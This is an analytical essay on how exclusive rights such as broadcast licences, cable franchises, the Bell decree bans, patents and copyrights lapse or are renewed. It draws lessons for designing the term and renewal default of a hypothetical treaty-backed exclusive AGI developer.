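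In practice, an incumbent with a good record usually kept its licence. The *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*, a collection of policy papers from the early 1970s, cites a 1951 case about the station WBAL. The newcomer did better on several criteria, including whether the owners lived locally, whether they would run the station themselves, and whether they owned other media (*diversification*). The FCC still preferred WBAL because it considered past performance the most reliable guide to future performance.

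In 1965 the FCC published criteria for choosing among new applicants, which stressed diversification and the owners' part in running the station. It did not settle how to treat a licence holder seeking renewal, and it left that question open again a year later when it ordered a hearing between the broadcaster RKO and a challenger called Fidelity. Station owners had some reason to think their records would still protect them.

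In January 1969, the FCC took Channel 5 in Boston from WHDH, which had broadcast on it for more than a decade, and gave it to a challenger, Boston Broadcasters. WHDH belonged to a newspaper publisher, and its owners played little part in running the station. The FCC counted both facts against WHDH, much as it would have for a new applicant, and gave the station no credit for its record, which the FCC considered only average.

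The case was unusual. The head of the company had met the FCC's chairman privately while the original licence was in dispute, and the FCC had later given WHDH a licence for only four months. Few other stations had such a weak claim to their channels, but many belonged to newspapers or to groups that owned several stations, and these owners feared that they would lose their licences next.

Broadcasters turned to Congress, where Senator John Pastore introduced a bill to stop the FCC from considering any challenger until it had rejected the holder, but Congress didn't pass it. The FCC (1970) then issued a policy statement under which a holder that had served its area well, without serious failings, would win without a full comparison. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the policy because it denied challengers the hearing they were entitled to by law. The Nixon administration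 also proposed extending licences from three years to five to give the industry more stability.

### Cowles keeps Channel 2

In the next important case, the FCC renewed Cowles's licence for Channel 2 in Daytona Beach, Florida, although the challenger, Central Florida Enterprises, did better on diversification and Cowles had moved its main studio without permission. The appeals court cancelled the renewal in 1978. Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the challenger that the FCC had acted unreasonably and without enough evidence.

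The FCC reconsidered and renewed the licence again, this time under a new policy that treated renewal expectancy as one factor among several and gave it more weight the better the holder's record was. The court accepted this policy in 1982 in *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. It called past performance "perhaps the best evidence" of future performance, but said that the FCC had previously gone too far by treating the holder's advantage as impossible to overcome.

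The court also accepted the FCC's three reasons for having a renewal expectancy. A challenger may not keep its promises, while the holder's service can already be observed. Stations invest more in good programmes if they expect to keep their licences. And treating every holder as a newcomer might haphazardly reshuffle ownership across the whole industry.

The new policy changed few results. Mikva, another judge on the same court, later upheld the renewal of an FM radio station, WABZ, despite a challenger's objection that it duplicated programmes from its sister AM station. In 1984 the court complained that it had "too long hungered for just one instance" in which the FCC had properly denied a holder its renewal expectancy. RKO did lose a Boston television licence in the early 1980s, but because it had not been candid with the FCC rather than because a challenger promised better programmes.

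### Renewal without challengers

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave broadcasters roughly what Pastore had proposed. It abolished the comparative hearing and allowed licences of up to eight years. Under the present test, which the FCC (2026) sets out in a notice about renewals, the agency must renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations, and has no lesser violations that together form a pattern of abuse. If the station fails the test, the FCC can still renew on conditions or for a shorter term. It can offer the channel to anyone else only after it has refused renewal.

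Listeners, viewers and campaign groups can still ask the FCC to refuse renewal, but they cannot ask it to give them the channel. Rivals therefore have much less reason to pay for an investigation of the licence holder. Before 1996, a rival who proved that a station was failing its viewers might win the channel, but now the most they could gain is a chance to compete for it later.

The FCC seldom agrees with those who do object. Two groups opposed renewing the licences of 19 stations in Chicago and Milwaukee over their coverage of local elections in 2004. According to TV Technology's *FCC Denies Second Petition Against License Renewals*, the FCC found no evidence that the stations had used their editorial discretion in bad faith. TV Technology's *FCC rejects call for denial of 18 Chicago TV station licenses* reports that the FCC also rejected a newspaper's request to stop the renewal of 18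 Chicago stations' licences. The paper had accused the stations of neglecting news and children's programmes.

Milder penalties are easier to find than refusals. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that a Mississippi radio station had its licence renewed for only one year after it repeatedly broke the rules on keeping public records. A count of refusals would not include this case, though the owner now faces another review seven years early.

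### Calling in ABC's licences early

An eight-year licence protects a station for the full term only if the FCC waits until the end to consider renewal. In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC, Disney's television network, to apply within 30 days to renew the licences of all eight of its stations. According to WABC-TV's *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal*, none of the licences was due for renewal before 2028, and the New York station's ran until 2031. The FCC's three-paragraph order, *In the Matter of The Walt Disney Company* (2026), gives as its main reason an investigation into possible unlawful discrimination, for which it calls early renewal "essential".

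ABC replied that it had already produced more than 11,000 pages of documents for that investigation. It also argued that the rule on early renewal was a relic of the days of comparative hearings. ABC said the FCC had not used the rule in more than 50 years until the day before, when it called in the licences of the company Bridge News. The FCC (2026) lists 83 Bridge News licences. Its inquiry into Bridge News concerned whether someone else had taken control of the stations without permission, which is more obviously connected to their licences than the subject of the ABC investigation.

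The order to ABC came a day after President Trump called for the network to fire Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host who had made jokes he disliked. In August, ABC asked a federal court to intervene (*Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2026). On 25 November, Judge Loren AliKhan found that ABC would probably prove that the FCC was retaliating against it for its programmes (Lindsay, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*, 2026). She stopped the early reviews but let the FCC's other investigations continue. A few days later, Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said that the FCC could appeal and expected to win (TV Technology, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*).

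The FCC had not refused any ABC licence, but the threat had already affected what ABC broadcast. According to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*, AliKhan cited the network's decisions to livestream a speech by Trump in July and to put an interview with a political candidate on YouTube instead of television. Holders can therefore have reason to fear renewal even when refusals are rare. If the government can review a licence whenever it likes, the holder isn't secure even during the current term, so a treaty that promised a developer ten secure years would have to say who could open an early review, and on what grounds.

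The FCC can leave objectors waiting by putting off a decision. An advocacy group has been challenging the licence of Fox's station in Philadelphia, and in October 2026 it accused the FCC of trying to evade judicial review. In November the FCC asked the appeals court not to force it to review the challenge, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*. A station may keep broadcasting while its renewal is pending, so American broadcast licences continue by default until the FCC decides.

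### Bidding for a monopoly

A company with an exclusive franchise to supply a city with electricity or cable television may have no competitors, unlike broadcasters in a city, which compete with one another for viewers. American governments have usually dealt with this by regulating the company's prices. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a well-run auction for the franchise could make price regulation unnecessary.

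Demsetz gave the example of a state where one factory can make all the car licence plates more cheaply than two could. The state will end up with a single supplier, but that supplier need not charge a monopoly price. If many firms can bid for the contract, and the state gives it to the one that offers drivers the lowest price per plate, competition will push the price close to cost. If the state instead gave the contract to the firm that paid it the most, as British governments did when they sold charters, the winner would charge drivers a monopoly price to recover what it had paid.

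Demsetz's example of licence plates suits his argument because a state can change suppliers without much trouble. He set aside long-lasting equipment and uncertainty about the future. Oliver Williamson replied in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) that these two things cause most of the difficulty for a service like cable television.

Like the Bank of England's charters, a long franchise is an incomplete contract. The city and the company will have to renegotiate as costs and technology change, and the city will need officials to check what the company does. The result is much like the regulation that the auction was meant to replace. Short contracts avoid some of these problems by letting the city hold a new auction every few years, but the bidders are no longer equal at the second auction.

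Suppose the holder has laid cables that will last another ten years. It can run the service for $5 million a year, while a better-organised rival could do it for $4 million. If the rival must lay its own cables for $20 million, it needs another $2 million a year to recover the cost, ignoring interest. The rival can't bid below $6 million a year without losing money, so the holder can win with a bid of $5.9 million even though it runs the service less efficiently.

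The city could avoid this by making the holder sell its cables to the winner, but then someone has to set a price. The holder knows best what condition the cables are in and has an incentive to exaggerate their value. A rival also can't easily buy the holder's staff's knowledge of the system's faults and customers, or their years of working with the city's officials.

Williamson supported his argument with a detailed study of Oakland, California. In 1970 the city awarded a cable franchise to a company that had offered to charge about half as much for basic service as the next-lowest bidder. Construction fell behind, costs rose, and the company asked for easier terms. The city largely agreed, because finding a replacement would have meant more delay and probably a lawsuit. All this happened during the first term, before renewal came up. The case shows how franchise bidding can fail, but it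 is a single city, chosen partly because it went badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often bidding fails.

### What happened when cable franchises expired

Mark Zupan found in *Cable Franchise Renewals* (1989) that American cities had replaced the cable franchise holder in only a handful of several thousand renewal decisions, well under 1%.

Williamson would have predicted this result, but Zupan also asked whether holders had used their position to get better terms. If they had, cities renewing a franchise should have received a worse deal than cities awarding one for the first time. Zupan found that the terms were broadly similar, which suggests that holders did not behave much worse when their franchises were about to expire.

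Perhaps cities could credibly threaten to refuse renewal and rarely needed to do it. Many cable companies also wanted franchises elsewhere, and a company that exploited one city might have trouble winning the next. But the comparison can't show that cities got a good deal, since first-time franchises, such as Oakland's, may have been poor bargains too.

The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 also helped the holders. It lets a cable company insist on a formal renewal process, in which a city may refuse only on certain grounds, such as poor service or a serious breach of the franchise. As with broadcasting after 1996, the city must judge the company on its own record instead of comparing it with a rival. The refusal rate after 1984 therefore reflects this legal protection as well as the advantages Williamson described.

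### When to favour the holder

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole found in *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment, and Bidding Parity* (1988) that a regulator should often favour either the holder or its rivals at renewal. Which side it should favour depends largely on whether the holder's investments would be useful to a successor.

Suppose a cable company near the end of its term can spend $6 million on improvements that will save $10 million over the next term, whoever runs the system. If the company has an even chance of renewal and would get nothing for the improvements if it lost, it can expect only $5 million back, so it doesn't invest. If the city favours the holder enough to raise its chance to 70%, the company can expect $7 million, so it invests. The city will sometimes keep a slightly worse operator as a result, but favouring the holder is still worthwhile if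 that loss is less than the $4 million net gain from the improvements.

Now suppose the holder's advantage is experience, which a successor could not use. The holder can provide the service for $80 million, and no rival can do it for less than $100 million. If the auction treats all bidders equally, the holder bids just under $100 million and keeps nearly $20 million as profit. If the city instead requires the holder to beat its rivals by $10 million, the holder has to bid $90 million, and customers save about $10 million. This handicap is risky because the city doesn't know the holder's costs. If they were $95 million, the holder would drop out and the city would pay a less efficient rival $100 million.

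Most holders have both kinds of advantage, and a regulator may not know which matters more. An exclusive AI developer such as MAGIC would have data centres and trained models that could pass to a successor, but its staff's knowledge mostly could not unless the staff moved too. The theory would support favouring MAGIC for the data centres and models and handicapping it for the staff's knowledge. However, a handicap only works if there is a rival to bid, and the ban on large training runs would have kept any rival from gaining comparable experience.

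### Investment near the end of a term

A holder becomes less willing to invest as its term runs out. Suppose a machine costs $10 million, lasts ten years and saves $2 million a year. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself in five years. A company that knows it will lose its 15-year franchise at the end will buy the machine in the first ten years but not after that, even though the machine would still save $20 million over its life.

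This is a good argument for some renewal expectancy, but it doesn't justify near-certain renewal. With three years left, the company is sure of $6 million in savings and will get another $14 million if it wins renewal, so it will buy the machine if its chance of renewal is at least 29%. With one year left, it needs a chance of at least 44%. The company needs much more certainty only for less profitable investments. If the machine cost $16 million, it would need a 78% chance in the final year.

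Cities can also protect investment by paying a departing holder for the assets it leaves behind. When a city refuses to renew a cable franchise and takes over the system, the 1984 Act generally entitles the company to the system's fair market value, not counting the value of the franchise itself. A company that trusts this rule can keep investing even if it expects to lose the renewal. Disputes over the price would remain, as Williamson warned, but they may do less harm than keeping a bad operator for another 15 years.

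The other main defence of renewal expectancy is that it rewards good service, which compensation does not do. A station that expects its record to count at renewal has a reason to spend money on local news, but only if stations with poor records expect to lose. Central Florida's advantage-for-merit policy was sensible in principle, but the FCC applied it so generously that mediocre stations had little to fear from challengers. Broadcasters had another reason to serve viewers well, because viewers could change channels, whereas customers of an exclusive developer would have no competitor to switch to.

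## How did release on a condition work in telecommunications?

In 1982 an American court barred the country's regional telephone companies from several businesses until they could show that their local monopolies no longer threatened competition in those businesses. The ban had no end date. Under that test, the companies never got general permission to offer long-distance service. In 1996 Congress replaced the test with a checklist, which the companies eventually met in every state where they ran the local network.

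### Breaking up the Bell System

The Bell company stayed dominant long after its original patents ran out. Under the name AT&T, it ran the national long-distance network and made almost all its own equipment. Its 22 local companies provided the only local telephone service for 80% of the population, according to the US Senate's *Telecommunications Equipment Research and Manufacturing Act of 1990* (1990).

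A competitor such as MCI could build its own long-distance lines, but it needed AT&T's local wires to reach anyone's home. In 1971, 1973 and 1974, the FCC, which regulates telephone companies as well as broadcasters, ordered AT&T to provide some of the connections MCI needed. MCI could not offer full long-distance service until 1978, after it had won two court cases.

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. The trial lasted eleven months, and the two sides settled about three weeks before it was due to end. The settlement was a *consent decree*, a court order whose terms both sides accept. AT&T kept long distance and manufacturing but gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional groups in 1984.

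The regional companies inherited the local monopolies, so they could have treated competitors as AT&T had. The *Modification of Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) therefore barred them from providing long-distance service, manufacturing equipment and offering information services, such as electronic news and databases. It also limited their other business to local service, with a few exceptions, including printed telephone directories.

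Section VIII(C) of the decree required the court to lift a ban if a company showed that, in the market it wanted to enter, there was "no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly power to impede competition". According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Western Electric Company* (1990), the trial judge, Harold Greene, drafted this provision and the parties accepted it. Without it, a company whose request met opposition would have had to show that unforeseen conditions justified changing the decree.

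Old antitrust decrees could remain in force for decades. Zuckerman (1982) said in *Removing the Judicial Fetters* that more than 1,300 judgments in government civil antitrust cases since 1890 were still in effect, and that the Justice Department had begun reviewing them. That count shows how many restrictions can accumulate when nobody has to renew them, though it doesn't show what share of decrees lasted.

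The decree barred AT&T from publishing electronically over its own lines, but this ban was easier to lift than the regional companies' restrictions. After seven years, the court had to lift it on request unless competitive conditions clearly required an extension. If the evidence was inconclusive, AT&T would therefore win, while a regional company applying under section VIII(C) would lose.

### What the companies had to prove

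The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still necessary. For the first review, in 1987, it hired a consultant, Peter Huber, who found the local monopolies almost intact. Only one telephone customer in a million could reach a long-distance carrier without using the local company's network, and these customers accounted for 0.1% of the traffic. The Department found 24 of them in the country. It accepted that the local monopolies remained but still asked the court to lift most of the bans.

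About 170 organisations and individuals joined the proceedings, and the court received some 300 briefs totalling about 6,000 pages. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, Greene (1987) kept the bans on long distance and manufacturing. He let the companies enter businesses unrelated to telecommunications and carry other firms' information services, but they still could not supply the information themselves.

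Greene read section VIII(C) strictly. A company had to show that it *could not* impede competition, not just that it probably *would not*. Huber expected new technology to weaken the local monopolies eventually, but Greene said the court had to consider whether the companies currently controlled the local wires.

The condition was fairly easy to apply to long distance, although its wording sounds vague. Greene thought a company with a local monopoly could generally use that monopoly against competitors, so a company that still controlled the local wires had little hope of release. The companies argued that they had largely met their duty to give all long-distance carriers equal connections. Greene doubted this, and said meeting the duty would not have been enough anyway, because a monopolist could later find new ways to favour itself.

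This was a reasonable reading of the decree, but it gave the companies little reason to treat their rivals better. A company that connected every competitor promptly for ten years would have been hardly any closer to being allowed to offer long-distance service. It had to wait for a technology that let competitors reach homes without using its wires.

The Justice Department suggested a compromise in which the court would keep the long-distance ban but consider an exemption wherever state and local governments stopped restricting local competition. Greene replied that the cost of building a second set of wires did more than the law to keep competitors out. He also thought the court would end up reviewing telephone regulation state by state, and possibly county by county.

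### How the ban on information services ended

In 1990 the appeals court upheld most of Greene's decision but told him to reconsider the ban on information services. AT&T, the regional companies and the Justice Department all wanted that ban lifted. The court held that section VIII(C) applied only when one of the original parties to the decree objected. If none did, Greene had to ask whether letting the regional companies offer these services would be certain to lessen competition.

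The regional companies no longer had to prove that there was no substantial danger, because their opponents now had to prove that harm was certain. The companies submitted evidence from several economists, including Franklin Fisher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He argued that a company offering databases, for example, could move to another region if the local telephone company treated it badly.

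Judge Greene lifted the ban in *US v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1991), "with considerable reluctance", as a later court quoted him. Newspapers, broadcasters, cable companies, MCI and the early online services CompuServe and Prodigy appealed, but the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company* (1993).

| Ban | After the 1987 review | What happened next |
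|---|---|---|
| Businesses outside telecommunications | Lifted | Upheld on appeal in 1990 |
| Information services | Partly lifted | Lifted in 1991; upheld on appeal in 1993 |
| Equipment manufacture | Kept | Upheld in 1990; replaced by Congress in 1996 |
| Long distance | Kept | Upheld in 1990; replaced by Congress in 1996 |

The local monopolies of 1987 still existed in 1991. The ban on information services ended mainly because the appeals court changed who had to prove what, and AT&T's position affected which test applied. AT&T objected to letting the regional companies into long distance, where they would have become its rivals, so the strict test remained there.

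### Asking for exceptions

The companies could also ask for a waiver, an exception to a ban that otherwise stayed in place. Greene had granted some for car phones, because drivers often crossed the boundaries between calling areas and the benefit to them outweighed the limited risk to competition. Several companies then cited these waivers as proof that they met the general test for mobile services. Greene refused their request, warning that a company could connect its mobile network to its ordinary local network and so offer long distance across the country.

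Greene feared that easier waivers would encourage the companies to "nibble incessantly at the edges" of the bans. They had good reason to try, because a failed request cost them legal fees, while a successful one opened a new market and might help with the next request. In a later waiver case, the D.C. Circuit's *U.S. v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, the companies asked for the easier test under which the ban on information services had been lifted. The court applied section VIII(C) instead, and the companies lost.

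More than ten years after the break-up, the parties were still arguing in court about which businesses a telephone company could enter. The US Department of Justice's list of its filings, *U.S. v. Western Electric Company, Inc*, includes an April 1995 motion to change the decree to permit a trial. A month later the Department answered a motion from BellSouth, one of the seven regional companies, to remove all the bans.

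Congress had been considering other ways to end the bans. The US House of Representatives' *Antitrust and Communications Reform Act of 1994* (1994) would have let a company apply, after certain dates, to the attorney general and the FCC for permission to offer long distance or alarm monitoring. The House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) had also combined dates with applications. The dates in both bills were the earliest on which a company could ask for release. The bans would not have expired on those dates, as they would on a backstop date.

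### The 14-point checklist

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the court's role in deciding when the regional companies could offer long distance. Under section 271, *Bell operating company entry into interLATA services*, they needed the FCC's approval to offer long-distance calls originating in their own territory. ("InterLATA" is the legal term for calls between the calling areas that the companies drew up to prepare for the break-up.) They could offer long distance from other states as soon as the Act took effect, because they did not control the local wires there.

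A company had to apply separately for each state in its territory and show that it had met a 14-point checklist. Most of the points concerned how it treated competitors for local service. It had to connect its network to theirs, lease them parts of it, and sell them local service at a discount to resell. It also had to let customers keep their telephone numbers when they switched.

The companies could do most of these things without waiting for a new technology or for competitors to build their own wires. This mattered because, according to an exhibit in the US Department of Justice's files on section 271, a local monopolist could raise competitors' costs and worsen their service by withholding access, but the right standard for letting it into the long-distance market could persuade it to cooperate.

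Suppose a telephone company earns $30 million a year by keeping local competitors out of a state, and would earn $50 million a year from long-distance service. If it can offer long distance in exchange for letting competitors in, it gains $20 million a year. If long distance would earn it only $20 million, it does better to keep the local monopoly. Under Greene's test, the company would have had to give up the $30 million and might still have got nothing in return.

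The FCC still had to use judgement in applying the checklist. A company might formally offer to lease its lines while its computers lost competitors' orders, so the FCC had to decide whether the offer was real. It also had to find that approval would be in the public interest, a standard at least as vague as section VIII(C).

The FCC rejected the early applications. The first one it approved was Bell Atlantic's, for New York. Before the approval, the state's regulators had consultants pose as a competing telephone company and place orders with Bell Atlantic to test whether its systems worked. The FCC then approved applications for other states until the companies had permission throughout their territories.

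The regional companies could challenge the conditions in court while also trying to meet them. SBC, one of these companies, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally singled them out for punishment. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in September 1998, two and a half years after the Act became law.

### After approval

Once a company had permission to offer long distance, it had less reason to keep helping its local competitors. In the example above, it would already have the $50 million and could try to get the $30 million back. Greene had warned of much the same thing in 1987, saying that equal access was not permanent once achieved and that the companies might "chip away" at it.

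Marius Schwartz, an economist whose affidavit is among the Justice Department's papers on section 271, proposed a standard meant to deal with this. A company could enter long distance before local competition was fully effective, but only once the local market was "irreversibly open". This is a sensible aim, but it is hard to verify on the day of approval because it depends on what the company does afterwards.

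Congress also added safeguards for the period after approval. Section 272 required a company to provide long distance through a separate affiliate, which made it harder to hide favourable treatment or shift costs onto local customers. The US Code also barred the company from marketing the affiliate's long-distance service in a state before it had approval there. Unlike the long-distance ban, which continued by default, the separate-affiliate requirement would expire a set period after approval unless the FCC extended it.

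If a company stopped meeting the conditions, the FCC could also penalise it or suspend its approval. Suspension would have been hard to use against a company that already had millions of long-distance customers. In New York, Bell Atlantic agreed to pay if its service to competitors got worse. This threat was more believable because regulators could enforce it without cutting off anyone's telephone service.

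### Did the checklist open local markets?

The checklist measured whether competitors could enter the market, not whether they would succeed. Chessler (1996) warned that a market can remain uncompetitive after the barriers to entry have gone. Some telecommunications markets had been open for up to two decades, yet prices were still rising while costs fell. Chessler held that a competitive market needs a substantial number of firms with significant shares, which the checklist did not require.

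Competitors won local customers after 1996, many by leasing the regional companies' lines and switches. It is hard to say how much section 271 contributed. As the US Department of Justice noted in a 1999 address, the checklist largely repeated duties that the Act imposed on all established local telephone companies. Those duties might have brought in many of the same competitors even if the regional companies had not been offered entry into long distance as a reward. Cable and mobile companies could also reach homes over their own networks.

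The gains that depended on leasing were also less secure than they looked. When regulators and courts later cut back the right to lease whole local services cheaply, AT&T and MCI, the long-distance companies best placed to compete for local customers, retreated from the household market. Two of the local companies they were supposed to challenge then bought them. SBC bought AT&T and took its name, and Verizon, Bell Atlantic's successor, bought MCI.

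The checklist did give the companies a reason to open their networks, and callers gained new long-distance suppliers. But a regulator could have correctly found that a company met all 14 points in a state that never developed much lasting competition over the old telephone wires.

### A general standard or a checklist?

| | Section VIII(C) | Section 271 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company had to show | It could not use its monopoly to impede competition | It had opened its local network in specified ways |
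| Who decided | A federal judge | The FCC |
| Could the company meet it by its own efforts? | Hardly, while it controlled the local wires | Largely |
| What happened if nobody acted? | The ban continued | The ban continued |
| Result for long distance | Ban still in force 12 years after the break-up | Ban lifted throughout the companies' territories in less than a decade |

The checklist worked faster and made it clearer to companies what they had to do. Some of the difference in speed may come from changes in technology and politics, since the FCC was ruling on a later, more competitive industry than Greene saw in 1987. The FCC also had specialist staff, while Greene had to rely heavily on evidence from the parties.

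A company trying to get around section VIII(C) had to redefine a service or turn a small waiver into a general precedent. In 1993 the US Department of Justice was arguing in the appeals court about what the decree meant by an "affiliated enterprise". Under the checklist, it made more sense to do just enough to pass each point and become less helpful after approval.

The checklist was also easier to work toward because Congress could list the connections and services that competitors needed. A trial and years of complaints had already shown how a telephone monopoly could harm them. Such a list would have been much harder to write in 1900, before anyone had tried to compete in long distance. A general standard like section VIII(C) has the advantage of covering methods of harming competitors that its drafters didn't foresee.

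### Who gains when the condition is met?

The regional telephone companies wanted to meet their condition because doing so would free them from a ban. An exclusive AGI developer such as MAGIC would have the opposite incentive if its right ended once other developers could train powerful models safely. It would have reason to keep its safety methods secret, ask for more research or find fault with other developers' evidence. Its staff might do this sincerely, since people who have spent years on a dangerous technology can easily believe that nobody else is ready for it.

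MAGIC would be more like AT&T after the break-up. The ban protected AT&T's long-distance business from the regional companies, and AT&T opposed lifting it. Its objection also kept the stricter test in place. If a treaty gave MAGIC a formal right to object to ending its exclusivity, MAGIC could likewise make its rivals' task harder, even without a veto.

To copy the incentive in section 271, a treaty would have to let the excluded developers apply for release themselves. Each could train above the compute threshold once it had met published conditions, such as protecting its models from theft and passing an outside inspection. Developers would then compete to become safe enough to enter. MAGIC could still obstruct them if they needed its research or inspectors, so those would have to come from elsewhere, or MAGIC would need a reward for helping. Any trigger tied to what AI can do raises the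 same question of who gains.

Such a release would be riskier than letting a telephone company into long distance. If the FCC approved a company too early, callers might pay too much or competitors might fail, but regulators would have time to respond. If a safety checklist had a gap, a developer that passed it could cause harm that no later suspension would undo. Drafters might therefore prefer a general standard like the one in section VIII(C), but a standard that was cautious enough could keep every other developer out indefinitely.

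## Should a right lapse or continue if nobody acts?

Both tests for releasing the telephone companies left the ban in force if nobody acted. Such a default can matter more than the length of a term. If neither side can win a vote, a monopoly with a ten-year term that continues unless voted down could last indefinitely, while one with a 25-year term that lapses unless renewed would end in year 25.

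### Patents that lapse unless the holder pays

An American patent lasts its full 20 years only if its holder pays three fees. The statute, reproduced in USPTO's *2501 Introduction*, requires payment three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the grant, and each fee is larger than the last. A holder who misses a deadline has six more months to pay before the patent expires. According to Crouch (2026), only about 40% of patents now reach their full term, close to the lowest share in two decades.

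European patent offices usually charge a renewal fee every year, which gives economists more data. Schankerman and Pakes used British, French and German records from the 1950s to the start of the 1980s to estimate what patents were worth in *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries* (1985). They assumed that a holder pays the fee whenever another year of protection is worth at least that much. Suppose a patent is worth $500 to its holder in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. If the fee is $200, the holder pays for the fifth year, which is worth about $205, but not for the sixth, which is worth about $164.

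In Britain and France, more than half of the patents had ended by age eight, and only a quarter lasted beyond age 13. Some of the early losses were applications that the patent office rejected. In Germany, where the office rejected about two-thirds of applications, holders kept more of their patents at every age. But they gave them up faster after age six, when German fees began to rise much more steeply, which suggests that the fees influenced their decisions.

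Most of these patents were worth little. For British patents from 1970 that survived to age five, Schankerman and Pakes estimated the median value of the remaining protection at $1,861 in 1980 dollars. One in ten was worth more than $16,125, and one in a hundred more than $82,475. The highest values are the least certain, because paying every fee to the end shows only that each year was worth more than the fee, and the fees were never large. The estimates for patents renewed to the end assume that values follow a lognormal distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones. Leaving out the last three years of British data raised the estimated average value from $6,963 to $9,176.

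So the fees end many patents that hardly anyone would miss. They might also make something like Arditti's variable patent term workable. Suppose the government offers inventors ten years free or 20 years for $3 million. A firm that expects to earn $1 million a year from its invention will pay, because the extra ten years would bring in $10 million, ignoring interest. A firm that expects $100,000 a year won't. The two firms get different terms, even though the government knows nothing about either invention.

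Cornelli and Schankerman (1999), in *Patent renewals and R&D incentives*, argue that sorting inventions in this way can be better than giving them all the same term. A single term encourages firms that are bad at research to do too much and firms that are good at it to do too little. If the better firms can buy longer terms, they have a reason to do more research. In simulations of the best scheme, most inventions got terms within a narrow range, but exceptional inventions got far longer ones than existing laws allow. The fees also rose much more sharply than real ones. Charging fees in stages worked better than charging them all at the start if firms learned an invention's value only after patenting it. Actual fees pay for patent offices, and Cornelli and Schankerman see no reason to think those fees produce good terms.

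Scotchmer's *On the Optimality of the Patent Renewal System* (1999) is less favorable to sorting. She finds that renewal fees work at least as well as any other way of getting firms to reveal what they know, provided the government can add subsidies where necessary. But she also finds that, in plausible circumstances, all patents should have the same life. The main benefit Cornelli and Schankerman expect from sorting is that longer patents will make good research firms try harder. That can't happen in Scotchmer's model, because a firm chooses which ideas to develop but not how much to spend on each.

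### Copyrights that lapsed after 28 years

Under the American copyright law of 1909, a copyright lasted 28 years, and the owner could get another 28 by applying in the final year and paying a small fee. Owners renewed the copyright on only about 15% of works. The rest became free for anyone to copy.

In 1992 Congress made renewal automatic for works published from 1964 to 1977. A novel published in 1963 lost its protection after 28 years if nobody renewed its copyright, while one published in 1964 will keep its protection for 95 years even if the owner does nothing. Automatic renewal provided 47 of the extra 67 years, and the much more famous extension of 1998 provided the other 20.

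Under the old rule, owners sometimes lost rights they would have wanted to renew. The copyright in the film *It's a Wonderful Life* lapsed in 1974, apparently through a clerical error, and television stations began showing it every Christmas without paying. The six-month grace period for patent fees makes such accidents less likely.

### When the public has to renew

When a patent holder stops paying the renewal fee, it shows that the patent is no longer worth the fee to the person who probably knows most about it. A legislature's failure to renew a law is much weaker evidence that its members no longer want it. They may be short of time, or most of them may want some version of the law but disagree about which, as happened with Section 702.

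Paying to renew a right shows only that it is valuable to its holder. Part of that value comes from customers who pay more because they have no alternative, so holders will be keen to renew some of the monopolies that harm the public most. Patent law limits this harm by ending every patent after about 20 years, however much the holder would pay to extend it.

If MAGIC could renew its exclusive right by paying a fee, it would presumably always do so. Member states would supply the money, so the fee would only move public funds between accounts. An end date would restrain MAGIC only if someone else had to agree to the renewal.

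Legislators can repeal a permanent law and renew a temporary one, so the only formal difference is what happens if they do nothing. Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* that this difference matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort. A federal ban on certain assault weapons, for example, expired in 2004 after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent.

Alexander Hamilton defended one such default, the US Constitution's two-year limit on each grant of army funding. He argued that Congress would have to debate the army at least every two years, and that the opposition could warn the public if the majority went too far. Gersen finds this plausible but far from certain. Renewal debates may be as superficial as those Norton described, and it is unclear why a later Congress would not repeal a permanent law that was plainly against the public interest.

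Elbridge Gerry gave another reason for end dates when the first Congress debated a law on import duties. Some members thought the law didn't need an end date because Congress could always repeal it. Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. His argument doesn't depend on how carefully legislators think, so it applies more readily to an international body in which one member has enough votes to block the others.

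### A member with 52% of the votes

The draft treaty in Forethought's note sets out voting shares in enough detail to work out who could block a decision. Nine founding states would set up a project to build AGI, and members would need the project's permission to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP. A state's votes would depend on its equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. States in good standing would receive 10%, including non-members that neither train such models without permission nor attack members. Countries and companies that invest later could buy the remaining 23%.

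Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes. The draft sets a date by which members must replace it with something definitive, but has no rule for what happens if they can't agree. Suppose members had to vote on the exclusive right after ten years, under the two-thirds rule, and all the equity carried votes.

The United States could defeat any motion, because the others would have only 48% between them. Under a default-expire treaty, the motion would be to renew the right, so the United States could end it alone. Under a default-continue treaty, the motion would be to end the right, so the United States could keep it going alone. But the others could also defeat a motion if enough of them voted together. If they all disagreed with the United States, the default would decide the outcome:

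| | Default-expire | Default-continue |
|---|---|---|
| The US wants to keep the right, all others want to end it | The right ends (52% vote to renew) | The right goes on (48% vote to end it) |
| The US wants to end the right, all others want to keep it | The right ends (48% vote to renew) | The right goes on (52% vote to end it) |

The top row seems more likely. Forethought tries to win American support by pointing out that the United States would largely control the monopoly and could use it to entrench its lead in AI. A government that joined for this reason would probably prefer a treaty that continues by default.

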